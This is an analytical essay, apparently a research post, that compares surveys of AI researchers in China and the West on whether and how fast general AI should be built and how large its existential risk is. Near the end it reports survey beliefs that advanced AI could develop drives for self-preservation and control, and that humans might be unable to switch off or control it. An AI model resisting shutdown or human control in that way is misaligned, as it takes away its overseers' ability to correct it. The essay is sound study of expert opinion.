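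Scientists have also signed joint statements. MIRI notes that Zeng signed both the 2023 pause letter and a statement on AI risk that the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published two months later. Its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A later letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence had 50,000 signatures from around the world by the time the Center for AI Safety published its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

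Unlike a survey, a list of signatures records only agreement. Suppose that China has 50,000 AI researchers and 50 of them sign a statement. The share who agree with it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. The other 49,950 may have disagreed, disliked one sentence, worried about what an employer would think, or never seen the statement. A survey with a low response rate has a similar weakness, but it also records disagreement.

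Combining several statements doesn't solve the problem, because the same people tend to sign them. Organisers also look for famous scientists, who are older and more secure in their jobs than most people who train models at Chinese companies.

A signature also doesn't show what the signatory thinks about building AGI. Zeng warned of extinction, signed the pause letter, and is still working on general AI. These are consistent if he believes the danger depends on how people build it. He has said that only AI modelled on the human brain and on natural evolution can be truly beneficial to humans. The signatures do show that some leading Chinese AI researchers are concerned about extinction and willing to attach their names to that concern, which an anonymous survey cannot show.

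### What outsiders hear from Chinese laboratories

Further evidence comes from people who know Chinese researchers and report what they think. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, mostly from leading American AI companies and from universities, held in August and September 2025. The interviews covered an intelligence explosion, in which AI develops better AI, which develops still better AI, until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

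The interviewees who had some contact with Chinese AI circles reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues do not say how many such interviewees there were and quote only one, a professor from China. The professor had raised the subject on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that people thought an explosion was impossible or years away. The professor also described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and interested in making money.

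One professor's impression of replies on Weibo is very weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers think. Anyone can use Weibo, so many of the sceptics may not have worked in AI. "Impossible" and "years away" are also different opinions, and many people who fear an intelligence explosion would agree with the second. Field and colleagues call their material on international differences speculative. Only 14% of the 182 people they invited agreed to an interview, and they found ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations.

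The scepticism may not be specifically Chinese. Interviewees described similar attitudes in Germany and the United Kingdom, and academics in the study were generally more doubtful than people at the leading companies. The contrast may be between a handful of Californian laboratories and everywhere else. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen also has one less reason to oppose strong AI, so sceptics could easily support building it.

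Reporters and analysts gave a similar account in September 2026, after American AI leaders had called for a slowdown. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reported that some engineers at top Chinese laboratories considered an existential threat distant because the technology was still immature and their own models trailed American ones by months or more. In the same article, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that staff at American laboratories may worry more because they see more dangerous things. Chan's *China is scared of AI* (2026) argued that Chinese companies expect AI to take off much later because they have less computing power. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reported that warnings of doom struck many people in China as remote and distinctly Western.

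Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, gave a different account in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. Tse and the reporters may each have described their own contacts accurately, since he works with people who care about safety and they spoke to engineers under pressure to catch up.

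The views of company leaders have also changed since the 2025 interviews. In July 2026, Tang told his employees that Z.ai would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to Mint. He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research on how AI makes decisions. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported that by November Tang regarded self-improvement as a critical path to AGI and a source of new risks for human oversight. jacquesthibs notes that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Executives can expect AI to improve itself without expecting an intelligence explosion, but it would now be out of date to describe Chinese AI circles, or at least their leaders, as uninterested in the subject.

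Silence from the rest of the workforce is hard to interpret. In ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, a writer who used to live in Beijing recalls meeting many talented people who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time. China has few paid AI safety jobs and almost no private money for independent groups. A worried graduate in San Francisco can join a safety organisation, and observers will count that person as concerned, but in Beijing the same graduate will probably take an ordinary engineering job and go unnoticed.

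### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

The best-documented recent survey on these questions in China covers future elites, some of whom will become AI researchers. Corvino and Li recruited 1,028 students from the two universities in April 2024, through online forums that only current students can use. They paid each respondent a random sum between 3 and 20 yuan, and used WeChat accounts and IP addresses to screen out bots, repeat answers and outsiders. They broke down some answers by gender and university but not by subject, so the views of the students in AI are unknown.

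Four-fifths of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, but they were divided about a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems: 35.16% were in favour, 43.29% were against and about 21% were neutral or unsure. Support was almost the same as in the 2023 poll (33%), but opposition was higher, as supporters and opponents had been about equal in 2023. The different wording could account for the whole increase in opposition, because the students had no option for saying that a pause would not work, and those who thought so may have disagreed with it instead.

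The answers on existential risk look even harder to reconcile with earlier results. Only 17.32% of the students agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, while 63.71% disagreed. In contrast, more than two-thirds of Zeng and Sun's respondents saw an existential risk in strong AI. Both the populations and the questions differed. Corvino and Li asked how worried students were that "machines with AI" could eventually threaten the human race. A student who thought the danger was real but small, or a century away, could truthfully report little worry and still answer yes to Zeng and Sun's question. A third of the students did not expect AI ever to become more intelligent than humans, so they had less reason to worry.

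When students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI with the wrong goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks from AI, existential risk received more first-choice votes than anything except surveillance and loss of privacy. They evidently took existential risk seriously as a problem with AI, even though they thought other things were more likely to wipe out humanity.

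Corvino and Li also asked students whether they agreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Most (60.7%) disagreed, and 25.68% agreed. Disagreeing usually indicates support for cooperation, but students who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two countries did would also have disagreed. An even larger share (85.3%) supported regulation by the Chinese government. As in the 2023 poll, many people who did not want to stop AI development wanted it to be supervised.

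### Why polls of the public cannot fill the gap

The Chinese public is very positive about AI. More than 85% of Chinese respondents consider it more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% in the United States, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. A University College London survey, reported in South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs*, found that fewer than one in ten people in China worried about AI reducing the number of jobs.

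Polls of the general public are weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers think, because they include very few researchers. If one adult in 2,000 worked in AI research, a random poll of 1,000 adults would include an average of 0.5 researchers, so the national result would be practically the same whether every researcher in the country loved AI or feared it.

Estimating researchers' views from the public's answers would require knowing how the two groups differ. In the 2023 poll, people outside the AI field were more worried about AI's effects than people working in it, which might suggest that researchers are even more optimistic than the public. But the outsiders in that poll were largely professionals who had chosen to answer questions about large AI models, and they may have little in common with a typical member of the public.

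The public polls also concern AI in general, which for most people means the products they already use. Someone can like a translation app and have no opinion on superintelligence. Positive answers may reflect fear rather than confidence. As Asterisk points out, many people in China lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and in such a population optimism and fear can look the same. A worker who rushes to learn AI tools for fear of being left behind behaves much like an enthusiast.

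People can be optimistic about AI and still want to slow it down. In the 2023 poll, 487 of the 566 respondents expected large AI models to have a positive effect on society and 187 supported a pause of some kind, so at least 108 held both opinions.

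## What do mostly Western surveys say about whether general AI should be built?

The main surveys of AI researchers outside China include questions about when AGI should be built, whether research towards it should stop for now, or how quickly AI in general should advance. They do not repeat Zeng and Sun's yes-or-no question about developing strong AI. In the surveys that report locations, most respondents work in North America or Europe, although some are in Asia.

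### When should people build AGI?

Field (2025) asked the question closest to the Chinese one, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field, who later led the interviews about intelligence explosions, emailed 1,090 people in machine learning and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most recipients had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Field also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

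Field asked respondents "when we should build AGI". Of those who answered, 23% wanted people to develop more powerful and more general systems as fast as possible, 28% chose "soon, but not as fast as possible", 42% chose "eventually, but not soon", and 7% said we should never build AGI.

Field used a definition of AGI from Rob Bensinger of MIRI: AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and that may have other advanced abilities. This is more demanding than the usual idea of AGI because few people can match the best scientists, but less demanding in that a system that could only do research would qualify. The definition overlaps with Zeng and Sun's "strong AI", which included both AGI and superintelligence, but it matches neither because both had to cover every human task.

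The percentages also seem to come from fewer than 111 people, because Field's overall results, the split by occupation and the answers within each occupation all fit a total of 86. The table shows the head counts that the percentages imply.

| Group | As fast as possible | Soon, but not as fast as possible | Eventually, but not soon | Never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 13 (23%) | 16 (28%) | 23 (40%) | 5 (9%) | 57 |
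| Industry | 5 (36%) | 4 (29%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) | 14 |
| AI safety researchers | 0 | 2 (25%) | 6 (75%) | 0 | 8 |
| Other | 2 (29%) | 2 (29%) | 3 (43%) | 0 | 7 |
| Everyone | 20 (23%) | 24 (28%) | 36 (42%) | 6 (7%) | 86 |

Field gives larger group sizes: 73 academics, 18 people in industry, 10 safety researchers and 9 others. Scaling the groups in the table up from a total of 86 to 111 and rounding down gives exactly these numbers. Field also writes that "36" industry professionals preferred rapid development, which must mean 36%, or five people.

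The total is probably lower because the question about when to build AGI came after a short passage that respondents had to read two-thirds of the way through the questionnaire, and only 87 of them continued past it. If so, most of those who answered had just read a warning, because Field assigned the passages at random and three of the four dealt with the dangers of AI or other technologies. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. The warnings could have made people more cautious, but Field found that the passages barely changed their answers to other questions.

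The samples are too small to show much about differences between occupations. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of respondents who wanted AGI as fast as possible is 16% to 61% for industry and 14% to 35% for academia, so the two groups could easily hold the same views. None of the eight safety researchers chose "never", although they might seem the most likely to reject AGI. But eight people, largely from a single fellowship, cannot represent a profession.

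The low overall share for "never" is more reliable, with an interval of about 3% to 14%. Self-selection could have made the survey understate it, but even if people who reject AGI were only a third as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be about 18%. Field suspects that the survey instead overstated the share, because people already interested in AI safety were more likely to reply.

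However, the answer "eventually, but not soon" covers very different views. Someone who wanted to ban AGI for a century and then reconsider would have to choose it rather than "never", and so would someone who expected AGI to be safe in 25 years and looked forward to it. Field offered no "don't know" option, and no way to say that the right time depends on solving some problem first.

This makes it difficult to turn the results into a single level of support for AGI. If everyone who did not choose "never" counts as a supporter, support is 93% (80 of 86). If only those who wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible count, it is 51% (44 of 86). The Chinese figure of 77% lies between the two. The difference comes from the 36 people who chose "eventually, but not soon", who would have had to decide whether that meant answering yes to Zeng and Sun's question.

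### Should research towards AGI stop for now?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, asked about halting the research itself. It surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, which a panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. Two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

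Seventy per cent of respondents to the AAAI survey opposed halting AGI research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes a stricter condition, a halt until there are methods for fully controlling the systems. It also says the majority either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. The 2023 Chinese poll on the pause letter had a separate option for people who thought a pause would not work. If the AAAI survey offered only yes or no, some of the 70% may not have objected to a halt in principle.

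The condition also matters, because nobody can fully control even a car or a power station, and an engineer could take "full control" to mean that the halt would never end. A respondent who rejected that condition might still support a halt until developers had passed an achievable safety test. The 70% is therefore evidence of opposition to an open-ended halt, but only weak evidence about support for a shorter one. Since at most 30% favoured the halt, the share who would reject AGI permanently is probably even smaller.

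AAAI also asked respondents to weigh AGI against a broader goal. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* reports that 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. Not all of the 77% oppose AGI, since someone could want it and still insist that its benefits justify its risks. An acceptable balance of risks and benefits is also a hard goal to disagree with.

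The number of people behind these percentages is uncertain, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and neither The Decoder nor TechSpot gives a total for the AGI questions. Slightly over 55% of respondents (about 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 147) answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. AAAI's percentages for ethics and safety are mostly consistent with 160 people having answered. If 160 people also answered the AGI questions, the margin of error on the 70% would be about 7 points, and if 260 did, it would be between 5 and 6.

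That uncertainty would not overturn the majority, but respondents selected themselves twice, first by deciding to take the survey and then by choosing AGI as a topic that interested them enough to answer questions about it. AAAI gives the same warning about its results on embodied AI. Researchers who consider AGI a distraction may have skipped the topic, and some of them would probably have put other work ahead of it. The AAAI survey may therefore overstate how many researchers would put the direct pursuit of AGI first.

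In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, which further complicates the answers. For someone who expects current methods to fail, stopping AGI research means giving up a long scientific project to avoid a remote danger. The same person might want a halt if a laboratory came close to building AGI.

### How fast should AI advance?

A much larger survey asked about speed but not whether researchers wanted AGI at all. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) describes the survey, which a team at University College London ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from 165,226 who had recently posted AI papers to an online repository. The final data set has 4,260 responses, and the team believes the survey is the largest of AI researchers so far.

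O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it (5.3% of those invited), and the team analysed the answers of 4,260 (4.3%). About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. The group in China must have numbered roughly 300, about as many as the people working in AI whom Zeng and Sun reached. But the team doesn't report this group's answers separately, and the questionnaire was only in English.

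According to Tech Brew (2025), 29% of respondents agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", about four in ten disagreed, and the rest took neither side.

If the 4,260 people were a random sample, the 29% share wanting maximum speed would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. But more than 95% of those invited are missing from the data, so self-selection matters far more than sampling error. If people who wanted maximum speed were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about 17%, and if they were half as likely, it would be about 45%, still a minority.

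A researcher could disagree with the statement and still want AI to advance quickly, with a few weeks of testing before each release. The question also concerned AI in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of medical imaging or translation. Even so, the result is close to Field's, since the interval for the 23% who wanted more powerful and more general systems as fast as possible runs from about 16% to 33%, which includes 29%.

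O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI is inevitable. They gave no definition of AGI because researchers disagree about what it means. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that it is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Those who agreed were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, a statistically significant difference.

The link is strong, but at least four in ten of the researchers who thought AGI inevitable did not endorse maximum speed. Even if everyone who endorsed maximum speed also thought AGI inevitable, they would make up only 57% of the believers in inevitability (29 divided by 51). The share of believers who did not endorse it is higher if any of the other respondents did.

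There are several plausible reasons for the link. People who think AGI will arrive whatever anyone does may see little point in delay, and may want a trusted laboratory or country to build it first. Or people who are excited about AI may find it easy to believe that AGI is inevitable. Both answers could also follow from a general belief that AI is powerful and will keep improving, or from some people's tendency to agree with any statement in a survey. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that their statistical test cannot establish causes.

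Some of the other answers support the idea that belief in powerful AI explains both. Tech Brew reports that people who think AGI is inevitable were also more likely to see more benefits than risks. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues found that these believers were more likely than disbelievers to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry. Someone who expected AI to change the world might well see both larger benefits and larger risks, whereas an enthusiast who dismissed every danger would not answer this way.

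Beliefs about when AGI will arrive seem to matter less than beliefs about whether it is inevitable. In Field's survey, people who thought AGI "too far away to be worth worrying about" were hardly more likely than others to want it soon. The correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a sample of that size, the true relationship could be anything from weakly negative to moderately positive. Still, this suggests that researchers' wishes don't just reflect their forecasts.

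Believing that AGI is inevitable is also not, by itself, a reason to think it is good. Ageing is inevitable too, and few people want it to happen faster. Someone who takes inevitability literally has no practical reason to ask whether to build AGI, only how and when to build it.

The 2023 wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which ran from 5 to 24 October, asked about pace in a way that avoids some of these difficulties. Grace and colleagues invited authors from six venues, up from two in the 2022 wave, which had only 738 respondents. Researchers from the four new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two.

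Participants chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 5% chose much slower progress, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. In total, around 35% wanted progress to slow down and 38% to speed up.

Grace and colleagues told participants to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes a common objection to slowing down, that careful laboratories would stop while careless ones carried on. A researcher who opposed a pause for that reason could still choose "somewhat slower". The question therefore measures people's preferences better than a poll about a particular letter does, but it is further from any decision they could make, because nobody can change the speed of every project at once.

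The researchers were also judging the "current speed" of late 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Someone content with that pace might find today's too fast.

Critics of the ESPAI's design object mainly to its questions about extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, was one of about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the organisers treat researchers as experts with special knowledge of the future, which hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

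These objections apply less to the question about pace. People know their own preferences better than they know the future, and the five options let them show how much they disagree. Still, participants who had just been thinking about extinction might have leaned towards slower progress, so the ESPAI might overstate support for slowing down. O'Donovan and colleagues have their own perspective too, and present their results as a correction to the field of AI safety, which they think puts too much weight on long-term, speculative risks. It is reassuring that two teams with such different outlooks both found researchers divided over speed.

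### AI that has experiences

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked researchers whether developers should never build AI that has experiences of its own. Such AI is not the same as AGI, and it resembles Searle's strong AI more than Zeng and Sun's.

Researchers leaned against the view that developers should never build such systems (−0.70 on the scale from −2 to 2). At most about a quarter of the 243 researchers agreed with it, and the rest were neutral or disagreed. Members of the public who answered the same question leaned slightly towards agreement, with an average of 0.20.

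Researchers seem to have wanted governments to stay out of the matter. On average, they slightly disagreed that governments should encourage the development and use of AI with experiences (−0.22), disagreed somewhat more that governments should discourage it (−0.53), and objected most strongly to a government ban (−0.91).

The reasons for caution about a machine with experiences differ from those about AGI in general. Such a machine might suffer, so a person could oppose building it for the machine's sake and may have no objection to an AGI that feels nothing. The result still shows that AI researchers tend to resist outright bans, even when the technology is strange and its moral status is unsettled.

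### On what terms?

Many researchers who would let AGI research continue want conditions on it. In the AAAI survey, 82% thought that AGI should be publicly owned if private companies develop it, according to TechSpot. The Decoder writes "publicly controlled", which is a weaker demand because a government can control a company through regulation without owning it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% wanted public ownership and were also among the 70% who opposed a halt (82 + 70 − 100 = 52). These respondents may have cared most about who ends up in charge of AGI.

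Other results suggest similar worries about private power. A majority of the researchers in the University College London survey said the technology industry has too big a role in setting AI research priorities. Two-thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Most also wanted advanced models to be open source, although the team did not define "open source".

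Researchers may agree that private companies should not have sole control of AGI but disagree on the alternative. Public ownership would give control to a state, while open release would make the model available to anyone with enough computers, including people the state would want to keep from using it. A researcher could support both when asked about them separately, but it would be hard to apply both to the same dangerous system.

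Opinion on regulation depends on who would do it and what it would cover. About 61% of those who answered AAAI's questions on ethics and safety picked regulation as a key strategy for making AI safe. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts shared the American public's desire for more regulation. But in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, researchers were almost neutral on whether governments should now regulate AI with subjective experience (−0.09), while the public was clearly in favour (0.81). These researchers strongly supported safeguards by developers. They may have trusted developers more than lawmakers, or thought it too early to write laws for machines that might not exist.

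The surveys give little sign that researchers want to rule out AGI for good. Only 7% chose "never" in Field's survey, and AAAI found a large majority against even a conditional halt. There is no such majority on speed. Field's respondents split 44 to 42 between those who wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible and those who wanted it later or never, and the ESPAI's participants were nearly as evenly split on the pace of AI in general.

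The hypothetical Lin would choose "eventually, but not soon" in Field's survey and slower progress in the ESPAI. But she accepts that some risk would remain even after decades of work on safety, so she might well join the 70% in the AAAI survey who oppose halting AGI research until AGI can be fully controlled.

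## Why do researchers who see an existential risk still want strong AI built?

Of the 1,032 respondents in Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey, 796 (77.13%) said that strong AI should be developed and 706 (68.41%) said that it poses an existential risk. These two counts add up to 470 more than the number of respondents, so at least 470 people (45.54%) held both views. This means that at least 66% of those who saw an existential risk still wanted strong AI to be developed.

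The calculation works only if both percentages describe the same people, and they may not, because respondents could skip questions. This is probably not a problem for the whole sample, because its percentages appear to count blank answers. The percentages for the 63 honoured experts appear to exclude blank answers, and the calculation gives a minimum overlap of 51%. But 49 of the experts wanted strong AI and 44 saw a risk, so the overlap could be as low as 30 people, or 48%.

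Some respondents may have agreed out of habit. On each of the four yes-or-no questions for which Zeng and Sun give an overall share, between 68% and 77% agreed. If a fifth of the sample (206 people) would have agreed with anything, then 590 of the other 826 wanted strong AI and 500 saw a risk, so at least 264 of them (32%) held both views. Other respondents may have had AGI in mind for one question and superintelligence for the other. Neither explanation is likely to account for everyone who held both views.

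### How large is "a risk"?

Zeng and Sun's question didn't specify how probable the risk had to be, so a "yes" could mean anything from barely possible to likely. Researchers could therefore answer "yes" and still want strong AI built, just as most people who agree that flying poses a risk of death still fly.

In the ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked participants to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. At least 64% of participants gave the worst outcome some chance, 58% gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. If the same people had been asked only whether there was a risk, either a clear majority or a minority could have said yes, depending on how high a probability they required before calling it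 a risk.

Participants gave the extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%, and 38% of them gave it at least 10%. Each participant also answered one of three more direct questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median for each of these questions was 5% or 10%. The share giving at least 10% was 47% for the question about future AI advances causing this outcome, 51% for the one about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and 41% for the third.

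Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The higher share for loss of control could be chance, since the 95% interval for the four-point gap runs from about −1 to 9. But wording can also greatly affect this kind of estimate. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. In the same research, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

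In Scientific American, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suggested that surveys like the ESPAI attract junior researchers and people keen to be heard. Seniority made little difference to the answers on extremely bad outcomes, and only about 10% of participants said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. However, those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities, so the survey would overstate concern if they were overrepresented. The ESPAI is good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but it isn't a reliable estimate of that risk.

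### Why do so few name extinction as their main worry?

The University College London survey seems to show the opposite. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers by topic. Only 3.4% (about 126 people) named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses.

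Sorting the answers required judgement. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading thousands of them as the team's main coder and calls the result a corrective to media hype. Karanam also warns that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a further 4.0% worried about control or alignment (getting AI to pursue what people want). Adding the smaller categories for advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment brings the total to 12% at most, since one answer could count under up to three topics.

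These results are compatible with the ESPAI's because the surveys measure different things. The median ESPAI participant gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, and 38–51% of participants gave it at least a 10% chance. The 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their biggest worry. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance could easily name misinformation instead, because it is already happening.

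The ESPAI's participants ranked their concerns similarly. Of those asked about possible harms over the next 30 years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh of eleven scenarios by the share who considered it an extreme concern.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology rather than potential superintelligence. That is a lot to infer from one answer per person about what worries them most, which is weak evidence of what they consider possible. But the answers do suggest that for most researchers, extinction is one possibility among many and doesn't dominate their view of the field. This may explain why so many see an existential risk and still want strong AI.

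### The same combination outside China

Researchers elsewhere also combine high hopes with serious fears. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) surveyed 2,352 researchers at American institutions who had written AI papers, in March and April 2022 (response rate 8%). They rated how likely AI was to have various effects, on a scale from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). Bao grouped the respondents by their ratings of eight of these effects. The four benefits were a stronger economy, better national security, better health and help against terrorism. The four risks were worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties and job losses.

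Bao did not decide in advance what counted as a high-risk or high-benefit respondent. Latent class analysis, the method in the 2022 work, assumes that the sample contains several hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. Bao first reduced the ratings to three levels: unlikely, somewhat likely and likely. If *π*ₖ is the share of people in group *k*, and *a*₁ to *a*₈ are one person's answers, the model is:

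*P*(*a*₁, …, *a*₈) = Σₖ *π*ₖ × *P*(*a*₁ | *k*) × … × *P*(*a*₈ | *k*)

A computer searches for the group sizes and answer probabilities that best fit the data. Bao repeated this for different numbers of groups and chose five, which scored best on a measure that favors close fit and fewer groups. The largest group, 41% of the sample, rated both the risks and the benefits as likely. Bao calls these people ambivalent, which here does not mean undecided.

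Bao, Calice and Brossard published a later analysis of the survey in 2025, using latent profile analysis, which works with average ratings instead of separate answer categories. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 40.9% of respondents were ambivalent, 28.8% ambiguous, 20.6% positive, 9.5% sceptical and 0.2% indifferent. The ambivalent group was almost the same size as in the earlier analysis, but the sceptics had made up 21% there, so the sizes of some groups depend heavily on the method.

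Bao's results show that scientists who expect serious harm from AI often expect great benefits too. They don't show that 41% of AI scientists saw an existential risk, because none of the eight effects was extinction. The ESPAI, which did include extinction, found something similar. Of its participants, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About a third of everyone who answered therefore held both views (0.68 × 0.48 = 0.33).

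Bao and the ESPAI did not ask whether to build strong AI, but Field asked when people should build AGI. Only 7% chose "never", while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the 77% also holds for the people who answered the question about building AGI, at least 70% of them agreed without choosing "never". But someone can agree that researchers should be concerned without thinking the risk is high. In the same survey, 43% thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth must have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated.

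### Large expected benefits

The simplest explanation is that researchers expect the benefits to be worth the risk. Suppose success would be worth *B*, extinction would cost *L*, and extinction has a probability *p*. Ignoring everything in between, building strong AI has a positive expected value if:

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

If the probability of extinction is 5%, the condition holds when extinction is less than 19 times as bad as success is good. The limit is 9 times at 10% and 99 times at 1%. Two researchers who both put the risk at 5% can therefore disagree about whether to build strong AI because one thinks extinction is ten times as bad as success is good and the other thinks it is a thousand times as bad.

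There is decent evidence that high hopes for AI's benefits are part of the reason. Bao compared the AI scientists with a 2020 sample of the American public and found that the two groups rated the four risks almost equally, with both giving threats to personal liberties an average of 4.6. But the scientists rated every benefit higher, by 1.5 points for the economy and 1.3 for health. In the University College London survey, 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw a rough balance and 9% saw more risks, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The median ESPAI participant gave extremely good outcomes a 10% chance and extremely bad ones a 5% chance.

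Zeng and Sun also think their respondents accepted strong AI mainly because it would make production more efficient and life more convenient. They base this on the written answers, but don't show that people who named more benefits were more likely to support development. Most of the benefits also look small beside extinction, and few people would knowingly risk the human race for convenience. A few respondents objected that other means could bring the same benefits. If narrow AI could deliver most of the productivity and medical progress, *B* should include only what strong AI would add.

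Some of the honoured experts hoped for larger benefits, such as improving humanity's overall ability to survive and develop. Someone who expects benefits that large may find a 5% risk easier to accept.

### Can people keep it under control?

A researcher might accept a danger in principle because they think engineers could deal with it in practice. To test this idea, Field asked people to rate nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then looked at which answers tended to occur together.

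Field found two clusters of belief. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to think future AI would have no goals of its own, that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They also tended to want AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Average agreement that people can always turn AI off was 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who said it should never be built.

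This is a useful clue, but the clusters are less firm than their names suggest. Field identified them from a network of correlations, many modest, and did not assign each respondent to a group. The average of 1.8 probably comes from only six people. Across the whole survey, 35% agreed that people can always turn AI off, while 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so neither view had overwhelming support.

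Field suspects that some people hold the tool view because they don't know the safety literature. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Learning about these methods may have changed their minds, but people who already worried about control are also more likely to read about it, and much of the literature is by people who share the worry.

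More importantly, the tool view explains why some researchers see little risk, but not why others see an existential risk and still want strong AI. Someone who is sure that the off switch will work has no conflict to resolve. It is more plausible that those who see the risk believe control is difficult but achievable with enough work.

Several results fit that belief. In the ESPAI, 70% of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. Participants also read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Most considered this at least a very important problem, and 57% considered it harder than other AI problems, but they generally did not think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems.

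Bao's ambivalent scientists saw great benefits in AI but did not think that society had the risks under control. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their agreement at 1.96 on average that society is prepared for the potential effects of AI, and at 2.19 that existing rules for AI applications are sufficient. They also tended to reject the idea that advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from unknown risks (2.29).

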